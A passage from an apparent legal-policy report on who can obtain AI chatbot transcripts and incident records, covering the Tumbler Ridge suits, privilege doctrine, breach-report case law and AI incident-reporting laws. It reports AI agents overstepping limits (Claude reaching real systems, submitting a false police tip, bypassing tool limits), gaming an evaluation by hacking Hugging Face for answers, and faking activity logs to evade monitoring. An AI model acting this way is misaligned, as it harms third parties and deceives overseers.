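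The Act's rules for remote computing services contain another obstacle. They protect material only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and is not authorized to access the contents for other purposes. A company that trains its models on conversations arguably has that authority. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a 2026 conference thought many chatbots probably qualify under both definitions, but acknowledged that these "technical and outdated definitions" might lead a court to conclude otherwise.

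*Snap v. Superior Court*, a California murder case, raises the same question about social media. The defendant, charged with killing his brother, wanted the brother's messages from Snap and Meta. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not protect them, because both companies could access users' content for their own business purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, and the case was still pending in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued in a brief that such access should not remove the Act's protection (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, 2025).

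If the appeals court was right, a user who let OpenAI train on her chats could have less protection than one who opted out, although both probably thought of their conversations as equally private. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality in *Heppner* has much the same effect.

The answer affects civil discovery as well as sealing. The Act's exceptions do not mention civil discovery, and courts have generally held that a private litigant cannot subpoena the contents of messages from a covered provider. The litigant has to get them from the user or with the user's consent. If that rule applied to ChatGPT, the Tumbler Ridge families would probably have needed the consent of whoever represents the shooter's estate.

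| Who wants the chats | If the Act covers the chatbot | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American police | Need a warrant | Could try a subpoena, subject to the Fourth Amendment and the provider's policy |
| Canadian police | Usually have to ask US authorities to obtain a warrant for them | Could ask the provider to obey a Canadian order directly |
| People suing the provider | Probably need consent from the user or the user's estate | Can use ordinary discovery |
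| The user's estate | Can consent to disclosure, though the provider may still refuse | Depends on the contract and local law |

A provider might be in a better position than the people suing it. One exception in the Act lets a company disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property, and OpenAI could argue that this includes defending itself in court. It could then quote helpful passages while the plaintiffs couldn't demand the rest. A judge probably wouldn't allow this for long, but the Act doesn't clearly prevent it.

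The Act matters more to a dead user than to a living one. Fourth Amendment rights are personal and generally end at death, so even if courts extend *Chatrie* to chatbots, Van Rootselaar's estate probably could not rely on that protection. Without the Act, the protection of her chats would depend on OpenAI's own policy, which according to Pfefferkorn requires a valid warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas. Even where the Act applies, it does not exclude evidence the police obtained by violating it.

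If the Act covers ChatGPT, it probably would not have stopped OpenAI from warning the police in June 2025. A provider may give the contents of communications to a government agency when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure. The Act counts only American agencies, so OpenAI might have had to send the chats through the FBI, but it could have given the RCMP the user's name and account details directly. The exception permits a warning but does not require one, and a company may honestly doubt that violent talk eight months before an attack is an emergency.

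### Who would hold the privilege?

If a privilege had covered Van Rootselaar's chats, she would have held it, and it might have survived her death. The leading American case is *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998). Vincent Foster, the deputy White House counsel, met a private lawyer in July 1993 to discuss possible investigations into the dismissal of White House travel staff. The lawyer took three pages of notes. Foster killed himself nine days after the meeting, and an independent counsel investigating the affair later sought the notes for a grand jury.

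The US Supreme Court held 6–3 that the privilege still protected them. It reasoned that clients may worry that disclosure after their death would damage their reputation, expose their estate to claims, or harm friends and family. It also reasoned that clients could not predict what would stay secret if judges could weigh the importance of the evidence after the client had died. The Court acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence on how clients behave. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in dissent, would have allowed disclosure when a criminal investigation had a compelling need for evidence that was unavailable elsewhere, or when an innocent defendant needed it.

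*Swidler* binds federal courts only where federal privilege law applies. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege negligence, which falls under state or Canadian law, and under Rule 501 a federal court hearing such a case applies that law's privilege rules. California's rule is weaker than *Swidler*'s. In a 2005 case about Bing Crosby's estate, the California Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege passes to the dead client's personal representative and ends once the estate has been distributed and the representative discharged. A family might therefore be able to read a document years later, if it still existed and the time limit for suing had not passed.

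Finding a suitable representative for Van Rootselaar would be awkward. At 18 she was still a minor in British Columbia, where adulthood begins at 19. A parent would often make such decisions for a minor, but she had killed her mother. A court could appoint an administrator, who would owe a duty to the estate, not the victims. Because the victims might sue the estate, the administrator could refuse to release evidence that Van Rootselaar had planned the attack, or might release all the transcripts hoping to shift blame to OpenAI.

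Giving the privilege to the provider would be worse, because OpenAI could then withhold evidence of its own possible negligence. Its sealing request had already raised a smaller version of this problem. Secrecy may have protected Van Rootselaar's privacy, but it also protected OpenAI's reputation, and the court could not easily tell which mattered more to the company.

Legislators could avoid this by ending the privilege at the user's death, at least in suits by people the user injured. But that could make users who are thinking about suicide less candid. A teenager who knows that his parents will be able to read everything after he dies may leave out what would have prompted the chatbot to direct him to help. *Swidler* relies on this kind of fear. But nobody knows how many users think about what a court might do with their chats after they die, and before 2025 most of them probably never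 considered it.

### The suit over Suzanne Adams's death

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology manager, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had talked with ChatGPT for months and posted videos of some of the conversations online. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his delusion that she was conspiring against him. The estate says OpenAI refused to give it the complete chats, so its complaint relied on the ones he had posted.

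Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal suit on December 29, 2025. OpenAI's lawyers tried to stop it because of the state case. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) reports that on April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit proceed because there was "substantial doubt" that the state suit would resolve it. He did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

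Whether Adams's estate could read these chats would depend largely on who held the privilege. If it belonged to the user, Soelberg, who killed Adams, would have held it, and after his death his representative would have decided whether her estate could read them. The representative has a reason to agree, because the Soelberg estate's own suit blames ChatGPT for his state of mind and would probably waive the privilege anyway. If his estate had not sued, Adams's estate might have had no way to get the chats.

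A legislator could borrow an exception from inheritance law, but an exception that covered Adams or the families in Tumbler Ridge would have to rest openly on the victims' need for evidence. Courts have long allowed evidence of what a dead client told a lawyer when heirs who all claim through that client dispute the will, because disclosure then serves what the client wanted. That reasoning does not fit Adams or the families, because they do not claim through the user.

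OpenAI's approach to disclosure has varied. It gave the court Adam Raine's full transcripts under seal but, according to Adams's estate, withheld Soelberg's. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the court rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the plaintiffs' quotations secret. Days later, the company accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, as it had accused Raine's parents of doing. OpenAI can reasonably want a judge to read a conversation and the public not to, but someone other than the provider should decide when the context matters.

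### What the transcripts show and what the moderation records show

OpenAI gave its fullest account of the Tumbler Ridge chats in a motion to dismiss on December 7. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, the company said ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts over 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help in over 500 replies. OpenAI also disputed the claim that updates in fall 2025 had made it easier for her to get violent content.

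These counts are hard to interpret without the transcripts. The 1,800 refusals would be about 90% of 2,000 prompts but only 9% of 20,000. Even if the rate was high, we would still know little about the replies ChatGPT did give, and one harmful answer may matter more than many refusals. A user who receives 1,800 refusals has also been very persistent, which might itself have been a reason to review the account again.

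An investigator would need the transcripts to find out:

- what ChatGPT said when it did not refuse, and whether it encouraged her;
- whether its safeguards weakened during long conversations or after an update;
- what she told it about her age, her mental health and her intentions, and how it took this into account;
- whether she returned on the second account to the subjects that had caused the ban.

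Other evidence cannot reliably replace the transcripts, because nobody can question her and OpenAI may have replaced the model.

The decision not to call the police is a different matter, and OpenAI's moderation records are the better evidence for it. They could show:

- when the software flagged the first account, and who reviewed it;
- what the reviewers recommended, who overruled them if anyone did, and on what grounds;
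- which criteria for reporting users to the police were in force in June 2025;
- what OpenAI did to stop a banned user from opening another account, and whether the second account was ever flagged;
- how many similar accounts the company found that year, and how many it reported.

The last item matters most for judging whether OpenAI was careless, and investigators can't learn it from a single user's transcript. Failing to report her account looks much worse if reviewers saw only a few like it each year than if they saw thousands, most of whose users never hurt anyone.

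A privilege for AI conversations would not cover most of these records, but OpenAI might still claim attorney-client privilege over some of them. If its managers asked a company lawyer whether they were allowed to tell the RCMP, that exchange is probably privileged under current law. OpenAI could then keep its reasons for the decision secret even though the chats are public.

OpenAI also argued in December that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" when a patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in 1976, in a case where a patient had told his therapist he would kill a student. OpenAI may be right about the law, since its staff do not treat users and see only a tiny share of their conversations. But the argument is in tension with Altman's call for an AI privilege, because California's psychotherapist privilege has an exception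 for dangerous patients, and any new privilege would need to address threats of violence.

### Requests from police and privacy commissioners

Canadian police can get chats without a lawsuit. Lee explains that an officer who reasonably suspects an offense can order a company to preserve data without a judge's approval. The officer can then apply for a production order, which a judge may grant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that an offense has been committed and that the data will provide evidence of it. When the company is in another country, treaties and cross-border procedures can slow this down. Canada's constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Lee thinks there is a strong argument that this protection covers chatbot conversations, but she knows of no appeals court that has decided the question.

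The RCMP's file may answer many of the families' questions, but the families may not get to see it. The province's public safety minister said in May that the investigation was in its final stage, according to CFJC Today's *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026), but OpenAI could still cite it as ongoing in the dispute over sealing. Because the only known attacker is dead, the police may never present their findings at a criminal trial. The civil suits are therefore the most likely way for the public to learn what happened.

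OpenAI wants those suits moved to British Columbia. In September it argued that they involve the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun laws, and that evidence from local witnesses would be easier to obtain there. Sharma replied that the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. Moving them would not guarantee more secrecy, because Canadian courts are also open by default. In *Sherman Estate v. Donovan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to seal the estate files of a murdered couple, and held that a party seeking secrecy must show a serious risk to an important public interest.

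In May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, and his counterparts in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec published a joint investigation into ChatGPT. They found that OpenAI had violated several privacy laws (BetaKit, *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*). Dufresne told reporters that Tumbler Ridge raised "a separate issue", namely when organizations should have a duty to disclose risks to the authorities (paNOW). OpenAI had told Canada's innovation minister that it would strengthen its criteria for referring users to the police.

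British Columbia's commissioner opened an investigation into the shooting itself and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. According to Lee, the commissioner is reportedly seeking the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report the account. OpenAI asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review the order, according to the Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner's office (OIPC) announced the challenge on October 27.

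So OpenAI was invoking British Columbia's privacy law in California while resisting the regulator who enforces it. These positions are compatible, since a company can accept a law and still think a particular demand exceeds the regulator's powers. But the regulator could probably have examined Van Rootselaar's chats in private, and a company worried mainly about her privacy would have less reason to resist a private review than an open court file.

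The commissioner's powers are also limited because they come from a law about personal information. That law is better suited to deciding whether OpenAI could or should have disclosed an account to the police than whether ChatGPT was safe for a troubled 18-year-old to use. Laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents address the safety question more directly, but they often require only a summary of what happened. With only a summary, the commissioner would have had to trust OpenAI's count of refusals.

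## Anthropic's October 2026 investigation: transcripts of evaluations and internal use

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude acted in unintended ways on real websites and servers while the company was testing it or using it for its own work. No member of the public was using the system, unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the plaintiffs wanted one ChatGPT user's conversations. Nobody confided anything in most of these sessions, so the main argument for keeping consumer chats private barely applies. But a company can also keep outsiders from learning about an incident by having its lawyers run the investigation.

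### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic had spent much of the summer searching its stored transcripts. It first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. On July 30, it disclosed three cases where Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

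The first search missed some transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, says the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

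The October 9 report covers milder behavior. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that the owner had restricted, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and called the impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was changing its training, and that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

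Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and other details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible for a public document, but it means readers cannot check whether the impact really was minimal. Anthropic had been more open about the earlier break-ins, when it released one transcript in full and agreed to give METR access to the others and to its staff.

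### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Claude filled out the site's form as if it were someone who might have information about a case.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic also told them it would publish a report on October 9. Police officials met with company representatives (Rosenberg, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip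 to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

The department criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip, an interval that includes the time it took to notice the tip. If the company noticed only in early October, it needs better monitoring, but if it noticed in August and waited until its report was nearly ready, it needs a rule about when to warn the people affected. The transcript of the test doesn't show when Anthropic noticed the tip, because it ends when the test does. An investigator would need the date on which someone first flagged the transcript and the messages staff exchanged afterward.

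The police have the form, which shows only the last step of what Claude did. Anthropic has the instructions Claude received, the steps it took and any reasoning it wrote down. Those records could show whether Claude recognized that it was giving the police false information, and whether it sent forms to other websites during the same test whose owners never noticed.

### Who could claim protection

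A privilege for users' confidences does not fit this transcript. Claude invented the task, and the employees who set up the test gave Claude technical instructions. Relatives of the murder victim would have a privacy interest if the transcript named them, but a court could protect that interest by redacting a few lines.

Internal use differs a little from evaluation, because an employee might ask Claude about a personal problem at work, or a company lawyer might use it to draft legal advice. The lawyer's session is probably privileged under existing law, so a search through a company's internal transcripts can turn up privileged ones.

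Anthropic could ask a court to protect its trade secrets, but such protection usually limits who may see a record and doesn't keep it out of the case. To withhold material altogether, the company would probably have to argue that its lawyers directed the investigation in order to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Its main authority would be *Upjohn Co. v. United States*.

The case concerned an inquiry by Upjohn's lawyers into suspected bribes at a foreign subsidiary. A federal appeals court held that the privilege covered only senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. The Court relied on the fact that the employees had spoken to the lawyers on their superiors' instructions, about their own duties, and knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and that the company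 had kept their answers confidential.

*Upjohn* would therefore protect what a junior engineer told Anthropic's lawyers about why a test used live websites. Someone suing the company could still ask the engineer under oath why the test used them. The transcript of the test would get no protection, because software made it during routine work and nobody wrote it to obtain legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Giving a copy to the lawyers later would not change that.

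The records created by an investigation are harder to classify. In the table, they are assumed to be relevant to a lawsuit and not unduly expensive to produce.

| Record | If engineers investigate to fix the model | If lawyers direct the work because they expect a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the original test | Opponent can obtain it | Opponent can obtain it |
| List of transcripts flagged as suspicious | Opponent can obtain it | Disputed, and harder to protect if software made the selection |
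| Engineer's account of how the test was set up | Opponent can obtain it | Privileged, but the opponent can question the engineer |
| New tests that recreate the incident | Opponent can obtain them | Probably work product |
| Report on causes and remedies | Opponent can obtain it | Depends on whether the company would have written it anyway |

The list of flagged transcripts matters because reading all 481 million transcripts, at one minute each, would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. An opponent who could not get the list could still send Anthropic written questions, such as which real websites Claude had submitted forms on. The company would have to give the facts it knew, even those it had learned through its lawyers. But the opponent would have to know what to ask, and few people would have thought to ask about a murder tip line.

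Losing access to the new tests could be worse. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 went on attacking, even though it recognized that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic published this unflattering result, but could probably have withheld it if its lawyers had ordered the test for a lawsuit. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment, because the tested models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released models.

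### How courts treated reports on data breaches

In published decisions, courts have not yet ruled on privilege claims over a lawyer-led investigation of an AI model's behavior, but they have often ruled on similar claims by hacked companies. Typically, the company's lawyers hire a cybersecurity firm to find out what happened, customers sue, and the company claims that the firm's report is privileged or work product. The three best-known decisions against companies all come from federal trial courts, so they do not bind other judges.

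In 2019 a hacker obtained the data of about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, this time under the lawyers' direction. In May 2020 a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report on the breach to the people suing it, and a district judge upheld the order in June.

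The Virginia court asked whether Capital One would have obtained a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation, and concluded that it would have. The work was the same as under the earlier contract, and the bank had originally treated Mandiant's retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. The bank also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court treated this sharing as evidence that the report had a business purpose. Whether showing a document to a regulator waives protection is a separate issue.

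In *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), hackers had broken into the systems of Clark Hill, a law firm, and published information about its former client Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman seeking asylum in the United States. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations. Its usual security vendor had worked to restore its systems, while a second company, Duff & Phelps, had helped its lawyers prepare for litigation. Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington found little evidence that there had been two. The usual vendor had produced no findings comparable to those of Duff & Phelps, and Clark Hill had admitted that it understood the attack only through its outside lawyers and their consultants.

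Boasberg used nearly the same test as the Virginia court and ordered Clark Hill to produce the Duff & Phelps report. The report recommended security improvements, and the firm had shared it with its technology staff and the FBI. Boasberg also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege. Under *Kovel*, the privilege covers communications with a consultant only if the consultant is helping the lawyer advise the client, and he thought Clark Hill had wanted the consultants' advice on security.

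The Pennsylvania convenience store chain Rutter's lost a similar dispute in July 2021, after an attack on its payment systems. The magistrate judge asked whether the company had expected litigation and had obtained a report from the security firm Kroll primarily to prepare for it. Under its contract, Kroll was to determine whether anyone had compromised sensitive data and, if so, how much. Rutter's own witness testified that he had not expected lawsuits at the time. The judge also found that the report contained facts rather than legal advice, so attorney-client privilege did not apply either.

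In each case a law firm had hired the investigators, but that was not enough. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz identifies other factors courts consider, including who supervised and paid the security firm, whether it worked with people other than the lawyers, what its report contained, and who received the report.

A company can win a privilege claim if its legal investigation is really separate from its other work on the incident. In 2015 a magistrate judge in Minnesota protected most of the disputed records of an investigation that the retailer Target had set up to inform its lawyers about a data breach. A different team had investigated the breach for the payment card companies, and Target gave the plaintiffs material from that work, so the plaintiffs could learn how the attack had happened without reading the lawyers' file.

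Anthropic's October investigation looks much more like ordinary business than preparation for a lawsuit. The company publishes a document about model behavior with each release and a risk report every three to six months, and it described the October report as part of an effort to publish more. It also used the findings to change its training. A judge would probably conclude that Anthropic would have done this work even if it expected no lawsuit. But Anthropic could almost certainly withhold a memo from its lawyers on whether the false tip had broken the law.

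### What investigators stopped writing down

A company that wants to win such a dispute has to change how it investigates. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects responses to cyberattacks, based on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security. Some lawyers restricted direct communication between the investigators and the client, or hired firms that did not know the client's systems so that the work would look separate from its usual security arrangements. Lawyers also limited who inside the company could see the findings, and in many cases did not want a written report. The company's engineers might then lack a full account of the attack when they tried to prevent another,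 and insurers had less information about which defenses worked.

These precautions make sense given the court rulings. Capital One's wide distribution of its report and the security advice in Clark Hill's counted against them. A lawyer reading those decisions would naturally keep the next report short, leave out the advice and show it to fewer people. *Lessons Lost* (2023), a companion paper that the three researchers wrote with the computer scientist Rainer Böhme, found that the legal steps could also slow down the response to an incident.

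The study provides good evidence that these practices exist and why, but weaker evidence of how much damage they do. Interviews can't show how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented, and the researchers could not compare similar attacks with and without lawyers in charge. Some of the lawyers' caution may be useful, since early theories about a breach are often wrong and can embarrass a company in court years later.

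The findings probably apply to an AI company investigating a serious incident that could lead to a lawsuit. Its lawyers would have the same reasons to discourage a frank written account of what went wrong. An engineer's note that "we knew the test could reach real websites and ran it anyway" would help people design safer tests, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use it against the company.

They apply less well to routine evaluation. A forensic firm often has to reconstruct an attack from scattered traces, so its report may be the only clear account, whereas a transcript records much of what an AI agent did as it happened, and investigators can work from it even if nobody writes a report. Lawyers chosen by cyber insurers also often manage the response to a breach, but AI companies run most evaluations to decide whether a model is ready and how to train the next one, and they have to tell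 their engineers the results to do so.

Some evidence would stay private even without lawyers involved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know which findings rest on evidence they can't see. An opponent facing a privilege claim in court learns less, usually receiving a list of the withheld documents with a brief description of each.

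### Would companies test less without protection?

Companies that fear their safety tests will be used against them may run fewer tests or keep fewer records. Suppose a company tests whether its model encourages self-harm and finds that it does so in 2% of conversations. The company reduces the rate to 0.5% and releases the model, and a user later dies. Plaintiffs could use the test to show that the company knew about the danger. They would have no such evidence against a competitor that never ran the test, although they could argue that failing to test was negligent.

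Some American courts have answered this concern with a "self-critical analysis" privilege for an organization's candid review of its own failings, but most federal courts have been unwilling to recognize it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in California on federal privilege law, held that even if the privilege existed, it would not cover routine safety reviews from before an accident, because companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits over unsafe conditions. The same reasoning fits tests an AI company runs before releasing a model.

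Some evidence for the court's view comes from environmental law. In the 1990s many US states gave legal protection to companies that audited their own compliance with pollution rules. Larry Morandi's 1998 evaluation for the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers and found that these laws made no significant difference to whether companies carried out audits. A factory's pollution audit is quite different from an AI evaluation, but the survey at least compares companies with and without protection.

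Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published embarrassing results without any special privilege, so it is hard to argue that no company would investigate its models without more protection. However, Anthropic is a single company that markets itself partly on safety, and nobody outside it can know what it chose not to test or record.

The fear that companies will record less has better support, much of it from Schwarcz and colleagues. The lawyers they studied let clients investigate attacks but discouraged investigators from writing down what they found. AI companies could similarly delete transcripts sooner. Anthropic found the January break-in in August only because it still had the transcript. Under a 30-day deletion schedule, the incident might never have been discovered. A company may generally delete routine records until it has reason to expect a lawsuit, and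 privilege law does not require it to keep them.

Giving lawyers a stronger privilege would not solve this, because the transcripts would remain unprotected and the company would still have a reason to delete them. Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect the work of responding to an incident whether or not a lawyer directed it, much as aviation law protects some safety analysis. In return, companies would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis of what happened. In an AI case, the engineers could write a candid assessment of their mistakes and circulate it to everyone who needed it. The company would have to keep the original transcripts and produce them, along with a factual account of what the model did and when staff learned of it. The Philadelphia police could then find out how much of the 81 days Anthropic had spent looking for the problem and how much it had spent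 deciding when to call.

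## Incident reporting laws: what regulators and researchers can obtain

No AI safety law required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip. California's incident reporting law was in force when Claude sent the tip, but it covers only much more serious events. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same threshold. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and gives regulators access to some logs, but the EU has been postponing the most relevant rules. The reporting rules in all three laws don't mention privileged material, so ordinary privilege law determines whether a company can withhold it.

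### California and New York

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

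- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behavior do not count.

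A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Adam Raine's death would not have met this definition, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting almost certainly would not have either.

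The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Companies file through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only large developers face the Act's penalty for failing to report, of up to $1 million per violation.

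New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. The governor first signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's four triggers and requires the same contents in reports, but cuts the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by putting off a formal conclusion, as hacked companies sometimes do on their lawyers' advice.

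Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration for large developers and that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on November 17. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

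California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The exemptions apply only to requests made to the agency. They do not create a privilege, so someone suing the developer can still ask the developer for its copy of an incident report.

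### The attack on Hugging Face

SB 53 had its first serious test in the summer of 2026. AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the evaluation's answers. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

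The official's conclusion is easy to accept for three of the triggers, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception trigger is less clear, because the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of deception. Whether the trigger applies therefore probably depends on whether the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer judges that first, and if it finds no such increase, the state receives no report to dispute.

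OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and has since asked California to strengthen the law. On November 18, a report commissioned by the governor recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact these recommendations. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also say that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

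### A summary or the transcript

A regulator with the power to demand records can check the description a company gives in a mandatory incident report. If Anthropic had reported the Philadelphia incident in SB 53's format, it could truthfully have written that a model submitted an inaccurate form to a public website during a test. The regulator would not have learned from that report whether Claude recognized that it was lying to the police, or what instructions it had received.

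SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which should discourage the worst summaries. But without the transcript, it is hard to prove that a summary is misleading. The Act doesn't require developers to keep transcripts of an incident or give them to the Office of Emergency Services. It requires them to keep some unredacted information for five years, but only when they have redacted a document they had to publish. Unless it already expected a lawsuit or an investigation, a company that deletes logs after 30 days could report an incident on time and have no logs left when an investigator asks for them.

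New York could go further without a new statute. Wiley notes that the new office may write rules requiring "post-critical safety incident information". The phrase seems broad enough to cover a follow-up report and perhaps the relevant transcripts, although a developer might argue that "information" does not include raw logs.

State attorneys general can also use their general investigative powers. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and can subpoena OpenAI's internal records, whether or not SB 53 required a report. Access to consumer chats is less certain. Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. If it does, a state agency would ordinarily need a warrant for the contents of chats, and an agency pursuing a civil case usually can't get one.

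Starting with a summary makes sense because a small state office could not read the hundreds of millions of transcripts that Anthropic searched, and a government database full of detailed attack methods would be a target for hackers. Officials can judge from a short report within 72 hours whether an incident is serious. They then need the power to have the relevant logs preserved and to demand a few of them, which neither state statute gives them.

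### The EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement or medical devices, to report a "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. One death is enough, whereas California's threshold for most incidents is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

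The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An authority can obtain them with a reasoned request. After an incident, the provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Act requires a system to log events that help identify risks and monitor its operation, but these logs don't have to include transcripts. A hiring system might satisfy this by recording that it rejected a candidate at 14:02 with a score of 31, without saving the text it read or the reasoning it wrote. If nobody saved the transcript, an authority can request other documents but can't obtain the conversation.

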